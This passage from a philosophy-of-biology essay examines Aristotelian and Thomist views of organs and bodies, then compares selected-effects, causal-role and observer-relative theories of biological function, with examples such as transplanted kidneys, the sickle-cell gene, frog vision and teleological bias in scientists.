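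### A body that cannot lack life

The homonymy principle creates a difficulty for Aristotle's account of soul and body. Ackrill (1973) gives the classic statement in *Aristotle's Definitions of "Psuche"*. We can separate matter from form in a bronze sphere because the same bronze could have had a different shape. In an animal, the soul is supposed to be the form and the body the matter. But if a dead body is a body in name only, the body could not have existed without being alive.

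Aristotle defines the soul as the "first actuality" of a natural body that has organs, meaning the life an animal has even when asleep. He also describes that body as potentially alive. Ackrill points out that an eye has to be able to see to be an eye at all, so a body with real organs is already alive, not merely potentially alive. Ackrill therefore objects that matter should be something that might have lacked its form, but an animal's body could not have lacked its soul. He isn't accusing Aristotle of saying that the same matter both has and lacks a form.

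Dropping the homonymy principle would let a corpse count as the same body, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there would still be no body before the animal came to be. Its preferred answer is that an animal has matter at several levels, as a house consists of bricks, the bricks of clay and the clay of mud. An animal's organs cannot exist without life, and perhaps its flesh can't either, but earth and water can. Caluori (2003), in *Aristoteles über Leiber und Leichen*, also looks for a solution in Aristotle's different concepts of matter. The Italian article *Il "Problema di Ackrill" e la "Tesi dei Due Corpi"* (2023) argues against answers of this kind, on the grounds that in living things even the elements' relation to the form could not have been otherwise.

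Austin accepts the result. He identifies matter with a capacity and form with its exercise, and thinks that in a real substance the two cannot exist separately, which is why houses and statues are only analogies. This explains the homonymy principle well. But Aristotle first introduced matter to explain what lasts when something comes into existence or perishes, and matter that begins and ends with the animal doesn't last through either change.

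Aquinas can't use the answer from levels, because he holds that earth and water are not actually present in a living body. He has to rely on prime matter instead. This meets half of Ackrill's demand, since a dog's prime matter could have had another form, but not the other half, because nobody can pick out prime matter and trace it from one thing to the next.

### What lasts through a change

Koslicki's main objection to Aquinas concerns this kind of tracing. As Rooney reports, she argues that if nothing can survive becoming or ceasing to be part of a substance, then we cannot explain continuity through change. A corpse, for example, has the same height, hair and scars as the person who died a moment before. The historian of philosophy Robert Pasnau has said that this resemblance looks like a miracle if one form accounted for everything about the body and that form has gone.

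Many medieval philosophers avoided the problem by allowing more than one substantial form. John Duns Scotus, writing a generation after Aquinas, gave the body a form of its own, distinct from the soul, which could remain for a time after death. On his view, the corpse is the same body and keeps its scars for the same reason a living body does. Aquinas already knew some of the arguments for this view. One is that an animal moves itself, so one part of it must move another. The soul does the moving, and it can't be moving prime matter, so it seems there must already be a body for it to move. Aquinas replies that the soul, as form, makes the body actual and then moves it by a separate power.

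Rooney replies to Pasnau that Aquinas never denied that a corpse could have exactly the same colour as a living body. Aquinas held only that the corpse and the living body are different things, and that no essentially human property survives. Pasnau objects that the likeness is then a coincidence, and Rooney answers that each kind of thing has the potential to turn into certain others. That explains why a dead man leaves a corpse rather than a pile of snow. It does less to explain why the corpse has a scar on its left knee, since the scar belongs to this man and not to his kind. Rooney can say that a feature of a part may also belong to whatever the part turns into, but this restates the fact that Pasnau wanted him to explain, and which Scotus can explain.

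William Jaworski, another contemporary defender of matter and form, raises the same problem for things that enter a body. You breathe in oxygen, some of it binds to the haemoglobin in your blood, and the atoms later leave in another molecule. Scientists can label atoms with an unusual isotope and track them through this process. It would be odd if each atom ceased to exist when it entered the body and a lookalike took its place.

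Rooney says that Aquinas's view implies no lookalikes. An oxygen atom that was a substance changes when it becomes an atomic part of a larger substance. In air, two oxygen atoms share a double bond, while in water an oxygen atom has single bonds to two hydrogen atoms. Hydrogen burns in oxygen, but water does not burn. The isotope label first belongs to a free atom, then to a part of you, and then to a free atom again. Water can split into hydrogen and oxygen because of the kind of thing it is, not because it contained smaller substances all along.

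This shows that Aquinas's thesis is consistent with chemistry, but not that chemistry favours it. The changes Rooney describes are mostly in the oxygen atom's electrons. The nucleus keeps almost exactly the same mass and all eight protons, which chemists say are what make the atom oxygen. Rooney also argues that calling the atom numerically the same throughout would mean that it "differs in no way" once it is bound, but this is too strong. Aquinas himself thinks that a man can become pale or musical and still be the same man, so we can't tell whether a change in an atom's bonds makes it a different atom until we know which of its features are essential.

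Goyette considers water the hardest case. Water makes up more than half of a human body and seems chemically unchanged when we drink it. Goyette suggests that water has just the properties a body needs, so it may take on a new form without any visible sign. He grants that it would be simpler to say that a body has several forms, but thinks this has a worse consequence. If the water is already a complete thing, the soul can only move it from outside, as a sailor steers a ship, and an animal is no longer one being.

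That objection goes back to the third step of Aquinas's argument, where a form that does not make its matter exist can only be accidental. Defenders of several forms need not accept this. They can say that the soul makes the animal exist as a new thing without making every ingredient of the animal exist. Aquinas would answer that something made of other complete things is only an aggregate. But Aristotle's syllable is a whole whose letters keep their identity, and he says that it is not a heap. Aquinas's argument therefore works only for someone who already denies that one substance can contain others.

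### A kidney on ice and cells in a dish

Surgeons often keep a donated kidney on ice for many hours before joining it to the recipient's blood vessels. On a strict reading of the homonymy principle, it is a kidney in the donor, something else on ice and a kidney again in the recipient. Rooney thinks that a heart removed for transplant does become a different thing, but one still suited to pump blood, because it keeps the physical features that did not come solely from being part of a person. He also suggests that Aristotle and Aquinas thought severed organs lost all biological properties only because they knew nothing of transplants or of cells that survive removal.

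The concession is sensible but leaves little of the original principle. Aquinas supports the principle by arguing that anything that remains the same kind of thing keeps the action of its kind, and that no organ keeps its proper action once the soul has gone. Surgeons can now keep a donated kidney warm on a machine that pumps blood through it. The kidney may go on producing urine, and if it does, it is still a kidney by Aquinas's own test. The test also gives the wrong result inside the body. If a kidney stops filtering while the patient lives on dialysis, it has lost its proper action, so by this test it is not even a failing kidney. A defender can say that it is still a kidney because it is still a living part of the patient, but then its action is not what makes it a kidney.

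After a kidney transplant, the recipient's form is supposed to make the kidney what it is. Yet its cells keep the donor's DNA, and the recipient usually needs drugs to stop the immune system from attacking it. A follower of Aquinas can reply that both people are human, so it is a human kidney either way. Pig kidneys, which surgeons have transplanted into a few living patients since 2024, make that reply harder to defend. If such a kidney is part of the patient, it has to be human in kind, although its cells carry a pig's DNA. Otherwise it is like Captain Hook's iron hook, which Rooney says is no part of him because it never becomes living, organic material. But the pig kidney is alive, and it both cleans the patient's blood and is nourished by it.

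Cell lines raise a different problem. In 1951 doctors took cells from a tumour in Henrietta Lacks, who died later that year, and laboratories around the world are still growing their descendants. Goyette discusses an older example, a culture of chicken heart cells that supposedly lived for decades, though later biologists could not reproduce that result. He suggests that detached organs and cells have "transitional" forms, which belong to matter on its way towards or away from a natural kind, and that the laboratory only slows their decay. This is plausible for a kidney on ice, but not for cells that have been multiplying for seventy-five years. The cells need someone to feed them, but that does not show that they are decaying, since a newborn child needs the same.

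Aquinas's followers would do better to say that each cultured cell is a new living substance with its own form. Rooney's account allows this, since it holds that some kinds of parts can become substances when they separate. Aristotle, too, knew that some animals go on living when cut in two. But a cell in a dish takes in nutrients, makes proteins and divides much as it did in the body. If those activities show that it has its own form now, it is hard to see why they did not show this before. Aquinas would say that in the body these activities served the life of the whole. But these were cancer cells, and their growth was killing the woman they came from, so their activities did not always serve her life.

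Rooney shows that Aquinas's thesis is coherent, but the kidney and the cells are easier to understand if atoms and cells keep their own natures inside a body. Koslicki's theory, or one on which an animal has several forms, allows this and keeps Aristotle's most convincing claims, that an animal is more than a heap and that nobody can say what a kidney is for without mentioning the animal. But Aquinas's way of distinguishing an animal from a watch would no longer work, since both would contain things that exist in their own right. Anyone who still thinks the difference is deep has to base it on something else, such as the way an organism's parts produce and maintain one another, as Kant did.

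## Function as the effect a trait was selected for

Natural selection lets us say what a kidney is for without supposing that the animal's form makes the kidney what it is. Animals whose kidneys cleaned the blood well left more offspring than others, and those offspring inherited similar kidneys. Cleaning the blood therefore helps explain why kidneys exist. Biologists were already arguing in Darwin's lifetime about whether this kind of explanation keeps final causes or abolishes them.

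### Darwin and final causes

In 1864 T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, wrote that Darwin had dealt a deathblow to teleology as commonly understood. Ten years later the American botanist Asa Gray credited Darwin with bringing teleology back to natural science, and Darwin wrote to Gray that the remark especially pleased him.

Scholars still divide along these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the biologist Michael Ghiselin, who credited Darwin with "getting rid of teleology", with the historian James Lennox, who calls Darwin a teleologist. Lennox's case rests on how Darwin explained traits as well as the words he used. When Darwin asked why primroses have two forms of flower, he looked for the benefit of the arrangement and counted that benefit as part of the reason primroses have it.

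The two sides agree about most of the facts, including that natural selection needs no designer and that new variations do not arise because an animal needs them. They disagree about whether an explanation of a present trait by its past benefits should be called "teleological". It matters more whether such an explanation can do what philosophers want a theory of function to do.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

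In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Some biologists think that a zebra's stripes deter biting flies. If they are right, zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, and the flies stay away because the stripes are there. Stripes also please tourists, but that is not their function, because it is not why zebras have them. The definition also fits a sundial's pointer, which is there because its shadow tells the time.

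Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse described a scientist who runs a rubber hose from a laser to a supply of chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before anyone can repair the hose. The leak releases gas and persists because it does, so by Wright's formula releasing gas is its function. In another of Boorse's examples, a hornet in a woodshed frightens a farmer so badly that the farmer never goes in to kill it. The hornet is still there because it frightens the farmer, but hardly anyone would call that its function.

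Ruth Millikan objected to a different part of the formula. Wright denied that "because X does Z" is short for "because things like X did Z in the past", as *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) points out. But what a heart is doing now cannot have produced it, and Wright never explained what other sort of "because" he meant. Millikan's own account refers explicitly to what things like X did in the past.

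### The selected-effects definition

Millikan first set out her definition in a book of 1984, where it takes up two chapters. In the rough version she gives in the later paper, a thing has F as a direct "proper function" if it meets these conditions:

1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things.
2. Those earlier things did F, partly because of features that the copying preserved.
3. It exists partly because they did F.

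The leak in the hose fails the first condition because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. The heart's thumping fails the third condition. Past hearts thumped because of features that later hearts inherited, but the thumping is not why animals still have hearts.

Millikan intends her definition to cover words, customs and tools as well as organs. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) covers only organisms and ties the definition to genetics. On her account, a part's function is whatever effect of parts of that type contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Inclusive fitness also counts the help an animal gives its relatives in reproducing. A worker honeybee usually dies when she stings a mammal and usually leaves no young, but her sting can still have the function of defending the hive because the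 queen and other relatives carry the same genes.

A second kind of function, which Millikan calls derived, belongs to things with no ancestors of their own. A cuttlefish can match its skin to a background that no cuttlefish has met before. Selection cannot have favoured this new pattern, but it did favour the mechanism that hides the animal by producing patterns to match its background. The new pattern therefore has the derived function of hiding the cuttlefish on that background. If the mechanism produces a pattern that does not match, the pattern still has this function but fails to perform it.

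### Why a broken heart still has a function

On this definition, a heart's function depends on its history, not on what it can do in its present condition. A heart with a hole in its septum may barely pump, but pumping is still its function because it descends from hearts that kept animals alive by pumping. The same is true of traits that usually fail. Only a tiny fraction of sperm ever fertilise an egg, but fertilising an egg is the function of all of them.

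Millikan argues that a rival theory, which defined a part's function as what such parts usually do in normal conditions, would still need history to identify those conditions. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water or without oxygen. If "normal" meant average, sending all mice but one into outer space would change the normal conditions for the mouse left behind. If it meant the best possible conditions for survival, normal conditions would include a world without cats. The relevant conditions seem to be those in which this behaviour helped earlier mice to survive.

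Paul Davies, another philosopher of biology, has argued that the selected-effects theory cannot allow malfunction. If something counts as a heart only because it can do what past hearts were successful at doing, then a thing that cannot pump is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning heart. This is close to Aristotle's claim that a dead finger is a finger in name only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who adds a structural condition to what makes something a heart. Millikan's definition suggests another answer, since it groups hearts by descent rather than ability, so a badly formed heart can still count as a heart if it is a poor copy of earlier ones. Whether a very poor copy still counts is a matter of degree, and Millikan accepts that there are borderline cases.

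A drawback of the theory is that it makes function depend entirely on the past. Millikan accepts that, as a result, an accidental duplicate of an animal would have no functional parts.

### Harvey's discovery

More than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, Harvey knew that hearts are for pumping. Wright, Boorse and others concluded that "function" cannot mean "effect that natural selection favoured", since Harvey could not have meant that.

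Millikan answers that her definition is a theoretical one, like the statement that water is H₂O, and not a description of what people mean. People could recognise water by its look and taste long before they knew any chemistry. Similarly, a heart's complicated structure and its importance to the animal are good signs of a history of selection, and Harvey could recognise these signs without knowing about selection. She compares the signs to litmus paper turning red, which indicates that something is an acid but is not what makes it one.

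Neander thinks Millikan is wrong to give up on analysing concepts. She holds that the concept to analyse is the one present-day biologists use, and that they understand functions in terms of selection. This answers the objection about Harvey, whose concept may have been different, but it makes the theory depend on how biologists talk. Many philosophers deny that biologists generally have selection in mind when they speak of functions.

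Millikan's answer is better because it explains how Harvey and a modern biologist could both be right about the same thing. But a theoretical definition succeeds only if there is a single thing to define. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and Millikan admits that "function" might also refer to more than one thing. She bets that it refers to only one, at least where it means "purpose".

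### How recent the selection must be

Fossils suggest that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm or served for display, and only later helped some of them to fly. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for such shifts, in which a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, later becomes useful for another. These shifts are a problem for a definition of function by past selection that puts no limit on how far back to look. An ostrich's distant ancestors flew, so under that definition its wings would have the function of flying, and even a healthy ostrich's wings would count as malfunctioning.

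Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" theory avoids this by counting only the effects that explain why selection has maintained a trait recently. Ostriches use their wings for balance and display. If selection has kept the wings recently because of these uses, they are the wings' functions. On this theory, the useless eyes of some cavefish no longer have a function, because selection has not maintained them recently.

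Paul Griffiths had already suggested how to measure "recently". The relevant period is long enough that the trait would have started to degenerate if it had been contributing nothing. This period is short for an organ that takes many resources to build and maintain, and long for one that takes few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many critics remain unconvinced, and that some consider claims about when a trait gains or loses a function too vague to test. The vagueness is not a serious objection, since traits gain and lose uses gradually. The difficulty of testing is more serious for extinct species, whose history of selection usually can't be recovered.

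### What the sickle-cell gene's function explains

Biologists sometimes speak of the "protective function" of the sickle-cell gene, as Jared Diamond did in 1994. The gene is a variant of one that codes for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People inherit one copy of the haemoglobin gene from each parent. A single sickle copy protects against severe malaria and usually causes few symptoms, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease, which often kills young children if untreated.

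A simple model shows what selection does with such a gene. Suppose that in a malarial region people with one sickle copy leave the most children on average, and set their fitness at 1. People with no sickle copy have a fitness of 0.9, because malaria kills more of them, and people with two have a fitness of 0.2. Let q be the sickle variant's share of all copies of the gene. If people choose partners without regard to it, a sickle copy has a chance of 1 − q of being with a normal copy in the same person, and a chance of q of being with another sickle copy. The average fitness of each variant is then:

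- sickle: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q
- normal: (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 1 = 0.9 + 0.1q

While the sickle variant is rare, its average fitness is about 1, compared with 0.9 for the normal variant, so it spreads. As it spreads, more people have two copies and its advantage shrinks. The two variants have equal average fitness when the sickle variant's share of all copies, q, is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. Above that share, the sickle variant does worse and declines. At 11 per cent, about 790 of every 1,000 newborns have no sickle copy, 198 have one and 12 have two.

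Protection against malaria explains why the sickle gene has not become very rare. Without it, people with no sickle copy would have a fitness of 1, the same as people with one copy, and the gene would decline towards zero. The gene's share of 11 per cent depends on both this protection and the harm the gene does to people with two copies. If treatment raised their fitness to 0.6, the share would settle at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent, although the gene would protect no better than before.

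The model also gives an estimate of how long Griffiths's period would last. If malaria disappeared from the region, the gene's share would halve in about 12 generations, or roughly 300 years. During that time it would make sense to say that the gene was losing its protective function, but it would be odd to insist on a date for the loss.

In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues based a general objection on complications of this kind. A trait may be helpful when it is rare and harmful when it is common, or it may change the environment that selects it. In the model, sickle and normal copies have the same average fitness once their proportions settle, so selection no longer favours either. Christie and colleagues think that such cases are widespread, and that cases in which a trait simply spread because it was useful are too few to support a theory of function.

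Samir Okasha has replied that the problem is less severe if populations usually settle at a stable equilibrium. For example, in the sickle-cell model, if the gene's share fell to 5 per cent by chance, its average fitness would be 0.96 against 0.905 for the normal variant, and its share would recover. Protection causes this recovery, so protection helps to maintain the gene even when neither variant is gaining. But some populations never settle. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, each of which does well when one of the others is common, and their numbers rise and fall in cycles.

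Justin Garson's reply also covers these cases, because he requires a function to explain less. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) argues that a statement about function partly explains why a trait occurs in a population at all, and need not explain why most members have it. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females. Their unusual features have functions, although selection keeps them rare. This weaker claim is sensible, but it makes statements about function less informative. If we know that the sickle-cell gene is for protection, we know one reason why it persists, but not how common it is or whether it does more good than harm.

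### Selection without reproduction

A kind of selection also happens within a single lifetime. An animal tries various actions and repeats those that bring a reward. The immune system makes a vast range of antibodies and multiplies those that bind to an invader. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), Garson argues that such processes create new functions even when nothing reproduces. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused it to be copied more often than its rivals in a population or to outlast them (differential retention).

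Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most cells in a part of a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. When Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one of a newborn kitten's eyes for a few months, most of these cells came to respond only to the open eye, even after the other was reopened. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because the cells of kittens that had both eyes closed still responded to both. The synapses, or connections, serving the open eye seem to have displaced those serving the closed one. Synapses don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have acquired the function of carrying information from the open eye.

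Garson defends this by arguing that philosophers' reasons for accepting the selected-effects theory apply here too. The theory explains why a trait is there, distinguishes its function from its accidental effects and allows for malfunction. Competition between synapses does all of this as well, so the requirement of copying looks arbitrary. A follower of Millikan can answer that the surviving synapses already have derived functions, because natural selection favoured the brain mechanism that sorts them. The two accounts give much the same result for the kitten, but they differ when learning goes against what evolution favoured. On Garson's account, a brain that has learned to seek cocaine has a mechanism whose function is to seek cocaine. A function derived from a system for finding food and mates would more naturally be to find food and mates.

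Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory therefore allows one trait to have conflicting functions. Garson accepts this but replies that the traditional theory does too, since selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals. The reply is fair, but conflicting functions make the theory less useful to philosophers who define disease as a kind of malfunction. If an addicted brain is both working and failing, they need a further criterion to decide which of the two matters.

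Garson's extension has limits even in the brain. Many synapses grow stronger because the cells on either side are often active together, which is known as Hebb's rule. Garson says that if no other synapse loses out, there is no selection and so no new function, though the process may amplify an existing one. Two synapses could therefore carry the same signal equally well, but only one that had displaced a rival would have acquired a function through that competition. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain's wiring is due to competition. The same limit will matter for trained AI models, because their parameters mostly change by adjustment rather than competition.

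Critics have also raised the opposite objection, that the theory gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting the waves. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because the survival of one does not affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile in which the hard rocks grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that members of a population must affect many others, not just their neighbours. His critics then proposed rockfalls and rock tumblers, in which every stone hits many others.

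In a 2024 paper, Garson redefined a population as a group of things of the same type that use common resources and thereby help or hinder one another in using them. Mice that eat from one supply of grain qualify, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because they don't use anything up. The new definition also excludes Boorse's leak, because it has no rivals.

Garson's requirement still depends on what counts as the same type. In Britain, grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels partly by competing for the same food. If success against other greys can give a feature of grey squirrels a function, it is not obvious why success against reds cannot. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the requirement fails in such cases. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, prefers keeping Millikan's requirement of reproduction.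 That would exclude the rocks more simply but would not settle every such case, because critics have also described clay crystals that copy themselves and undergo something like natural selection.

### Flies or small dark things

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of these were flies or other insects, which the frogs could eat. In a laboratory, a frog will also snap at a pellet moved past it. If the function of the cells that trigger the snap is to detect flies, their response to the pellet is an error, but if their function is to detect small dark things, they have worked correctly even though the frog gets no food. Critics say that the frog's evolutionary history cannot determine which function the cells have, because its ancestors caught flies by catching small dark things.

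Part of the answer is that selection depends on causes as well as correlations. Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy that lets small balls fall through holes and holds back large ones. If all the small balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but they fall because they are small. In the same way, the frog's ancestors benefited from what they swallowed because it was food, not because it was dark.

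This shows why catching food mattered, but not what the cells are for. The cells responded to a small dark shape, the tongue shot out, and the frog got a meal. Each step helped the frog survive. Millikan ties the cells' function to the last step, getting food, because the frog's digestion needs food rather than darkness. Neander thinks their function is the first step, responding to a small dark shape, because a scientist who saw the frog snap at a pellet would not look for a fault in its nerve cells.

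Both are right about different parts. The frog's whole feeding system has the function of getting food, and the cells contribute by responding to small dark things. An account of organs can accept both descriptions, since nobody has to choose between saying that the heart is for pumping and saying that it is for supplying oxygen. The question is harder for philosophers who want functions to determine what a frog's brain state represents, because they need a single answer, and the history of selection contains a chain of useful effects but doesn't settle which of them is the content.

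### Are functions causes or effects?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that the theory has the wrong starting point. Two of their objections concern inherited features that do nothing useful. Heart muscle is red, and animals inherit its colour as reliably as its ability to pump. Impacted wisdom teeth descend from teeth that were once useful. A theory that gives a function to every trait that has survived selection cannot distinguish these features from a healthy heart. These objections are directed at a "bare" version of the theory, which requires only that a trait copy earlier traits with the same effects. Millikan and Neander both require that the effect helped cause the trait's success, and redness did not help cause the heart's success.

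Their other two objections apply to every version. They say natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work when they pump blood, keep warm and produce young, and without that work there would be nothing to select. Selection therefore "assumes function rather than explains it". They also argue that if each heart's function depends on the selection of earlier hearts, and that selection depended on hearts that already functioned, the explanation has no starting point.

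The regress stops once we distinguish having an effect from having a function. The first simple heart pushed fluid around a body, which helped the animal survive. Selection could act on that effect whether or not it was already a function, and it became one in later generations. A defender of the theory can also agree that organisms do all the surviving and reproducing. The theory identifies which effect of past hearts explains why hearts exist now, and the pumping of past hearts helped their owners survive.

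García-Valdecasas and Deacon reasonably object that selection favoured pumping because it already benefited animals, so it seems strange to say that the first useful heart had no function. They would define function by the work an organism does at each moment to hold off decay, such as using energy to replace the heat a mammal loses through its skin. On that view, the first heart had a function as soon as it helped. But it is then hard to describe a heart as malfunctioning once it has stopped doing its share of the work, and they leave a full answer to such problems for later research.

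## Function as relative to a question or an observer

García-Valdecasas and Deacon look for function in an animal's present rather than its past, but like Millikan and Neander they treat a heart's function as a fact about the animal. Cummins, Searle and the philosopher Daniel Dennett doubt this. Cummins makes a part's function relative to something we want to explain, and Searle makes it relative to what we value. Dennett thinks all purposes, including our own, come from selection and interpretation.

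### How to analyse a capacity

Not every capacity calls for talk of functions. A cork held under water rises when someone lets go, because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and a general law covers the case. No such law explains how a factory makes a car. Cummins describes a different strategy for complicated systems, which has three steps:

1. Choose a capacity of the whole system, such as the factory's capacity to make cars.
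2. Break it down into simpler capacities of the parts, and show how the parts work together to produce the result.
3. Assign to each part, as its function, the capacity that this explanation relies on.

A worker on a car assembly line may whistle, chat and tighten bolts. Tightening bolts is the worker's function because it is the only one of these activities that helps explain how the line produces cars. Similarly, biologists explain an animal's supply of oxygen by its circulatory system, and explain how that system works by what the heart and blood vessels do. They can then explain the heart by its valves and chambers, and stop when physics and chemistry explain what the smallest parts do.

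Cummins's definition explicitly includes the chosen capacity. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of how s does G, if x can do F in s and A adequately explains how s does G partly by citing x's ability to do F. We choose which capacity to ask about, but which parts help explain it does not depend on our opinions. For example, hearts help explain circulation and kneecaps do not.

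The definition seems to count too many things as functions. The circulatory system can make a throbbing noise, and the heart's beat explains that noise, so thumping should be a function of the heart. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving only if the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and if the way the parts fit together explains much of what the whole can do. Tracing a throbbing noise to a throbbing heart hardly meets these conditions, though he admits that this is a matter of degree. He also allows that thumping would be a function if it helped to explain something psychological, as it might if the sound of a mother's heartbeat calmed her baby.

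His tests do not exclude harmful capacities. Some tumours release chemicals that make blood vessels grow towards them, and attracting vessels is a function of those chemicals relative to the tumour's capacity to grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers consider this breadth a virtue, while others think it takes the account too far from how biologists normally speak. But a cancer researcher needs this sort of analysis, and can give it without suggesting that tumours are supposed to grow.

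Cummins also argued against bringing natural selection into the definition. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels the water seeping into the cell. Some marine species have one too, although their cells tend to lose water rather than gain it. Cummins inferred that what the vacuole does cannot explain why it is there. He argued that mutation produces an inherited plan and selection can only remove bad plans. This is true of a single mutation, but selection also makes some plans common, and further mutations then build on those. Selection therefore helps explain how an organ that evolved in many steps came to exist. The marine vacuole may be left over from freshwater ancestors.

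### What happens to malfunction

Cummins ties a part's function to what it can do now. His account therefore gives up the idea of malfunction, but it suits explanations of how a body works. A cardiologist who wants to know why a patient is breathless needs to know how much blood the heart moves and where it leaks, and the history of selection adds nothing to that explanation. The account also suits the study of fossils. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, describe how the palaeontologist Martin Rudwick worked out what extinct animals' parts could do by treating them as an engineer would, independently of any theory of how the parts arose. Cummins also does not have to explain how a standard of success could exist in nature. He allowed that a safety device that cannot prevent accidents may still have the function of preventing them, but only with reference to what its designer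 intended.

Physiologists seldom describe one particular heart. A textbook describes the normal human heart, which many actual hearts do not match. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies work use a notion of normal function that Cummins's original definition does not supply. Cummins's supporters can reply that the textbook analyses a typical heart, but they must then define "typical", and Millikan's example of the mice sent into space shows that it cannot be defined as the average.

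The two accounts conflict less than their supporters once thought. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, Ron McClamrock accepts that functional analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do now, but objects that Cummins went too far in ruling out history altogether. Millikan also came to describe both notions as apparently useful in biology. Suppose flying stopped doing pigeons any good. Cummins says their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, since we would still want to know how pigeons fly. On a modern-history theory, the wings would eventually lose that function, because flight would no longer explain why pigeons keep them. These claims are compatible because they address different questions.

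### Searle's thumping hearts

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argues that the heart's function depends on the value we place on survival. He says that calling pumping the heart's function lets us speak of better and worse hearts, and of heart disease. If we believed instead that the greatest good was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. On this view, Harvey could still discover the heart's function, but only because he and his readers already valued life.

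Searle uses this to pose a dilemma for selected-effects theorists. If "function" only names a certain causal history, it contains no standard that a heart could fail to meet. If it does contain such a standard, it means more than that history.

Millikan can accept a version of the first option, since on her account the history supplies a standard. Whether it is bad to fall short of that standard is a further question. Biologists say that the hooks on a tapeworm's head are for gripping the gut wall, and a doctor who wants every tapeworm dead can agree. Searle could answer that the doctor is temporarily adopting the tapeworm's survival as a standard. But on that reading nobody has to value anything. The claim is only that the hooks help the worm survive, which is Cummins's account with survival as the chosen capacity. Searle is more convincing about words such as "better" and "disease", since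 the fact that selection favoured something gives us no reason to want it.

### Dennett's drinks machine

Searle contrasts the purposes that people assign to things with the beliefs and aims of conscious people, which he considers intrinsic. Dennett rejects this contrast in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If the machine accepts a metal slug of the right size, we call that an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where its new owners choose it because it responds equally well to the quarter-balboa. Accepting an American quarter now counts as an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

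Dennett uses another example to answer the objection that a machine merely borrows its purposes from people. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you go into hibernation inside a robot that must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years. The robot will have to form plans that you could not foresee, and some of them may go against your interests. Dennett argues that if its goals are still only borrowed from you, then yours are borrowed from natural selection, because your body is a survival machine for your genes in the same way. But selection has no mind, so it has no original purposes for us to borrow. We can only work out what the parts and behaviour of a robot, an animal or a person would be good for, given how it came about. If two interpretations fit equally well, as they may for the frog that snaps at small dark things, Dennett thinks there is no further fact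 about which is right. On this view, the deployment functions that people give to AI systems would differ from human purposes only in degree.

Dennett has a good case against the view that a purpose cannot be genuine if its causes lie outside the thing that has it, but this does not show that all purposes are alike. The drinks machine got its purpose from an earlier purpose, whereas people did not if selection has no purposes. A person can also think about an aim and give it up, which the machine cannot do. Perhaps the robot can, but that would be a reason to say that it has aims of its own, rather than that nobody has. Interpretation matters less in the Panama case than Dennett's view suggests, because the owners chose the machine for accepting balboas, however anyone later interprets it.

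### Seeing purposes that are not there

Psychologists have found that people accept explanations by purpose too readily. In a 1999 study by Deborah Kelemen, young American children often preferred to say that rocks were pointy so that animals would not sit on them, rather than because bits of material had built up over time. Tania Lombrozo, Kelemen and Deborah Zaitchik reported in 2007 that people with Alzheimer's disease were more likely than healthy older people to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water.

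Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, tested whether scientific training removes the habit of explaining nature by purpose. They asked 80 physical scientists at leading American universities to judge one-sentence explanations true or false. Some explanations gave purposes that scientists reject, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Half the scientists had just over three seconds per sentence, and the rest had no time limit. Those under time pressure accepted 29 per cent of the unwarranted explanations, compared with 15 per cent for the others, although they still did well on control sentences. Students and members of the public accepted about half. In a second study, humanities scholars did no worse than the scientists, so the improvement seems to come from long education rather than from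 scientific training.

Some of the hurried scientists may have read "so that" as "with the result that", which would make the sentence about trees nearly true. The findings still give good reason to distrust the feeling that something obviously has a purpose, and they weaken any argument that relies on that feeling alone.

These results do not show that purposes are unreal, just as seeing faces in clouds does not show that there are no faces. To score the answers, the researchers had to decide beforehand which explanations were unwarranted, so they needed an independent way to tell good explanations by purpose from bad ones. A selected-effects theorist can offer one, since hearts descend from hearts that selection favoured for pumping and nothing comparable is true of rain.

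### Is most of the human genome functional?

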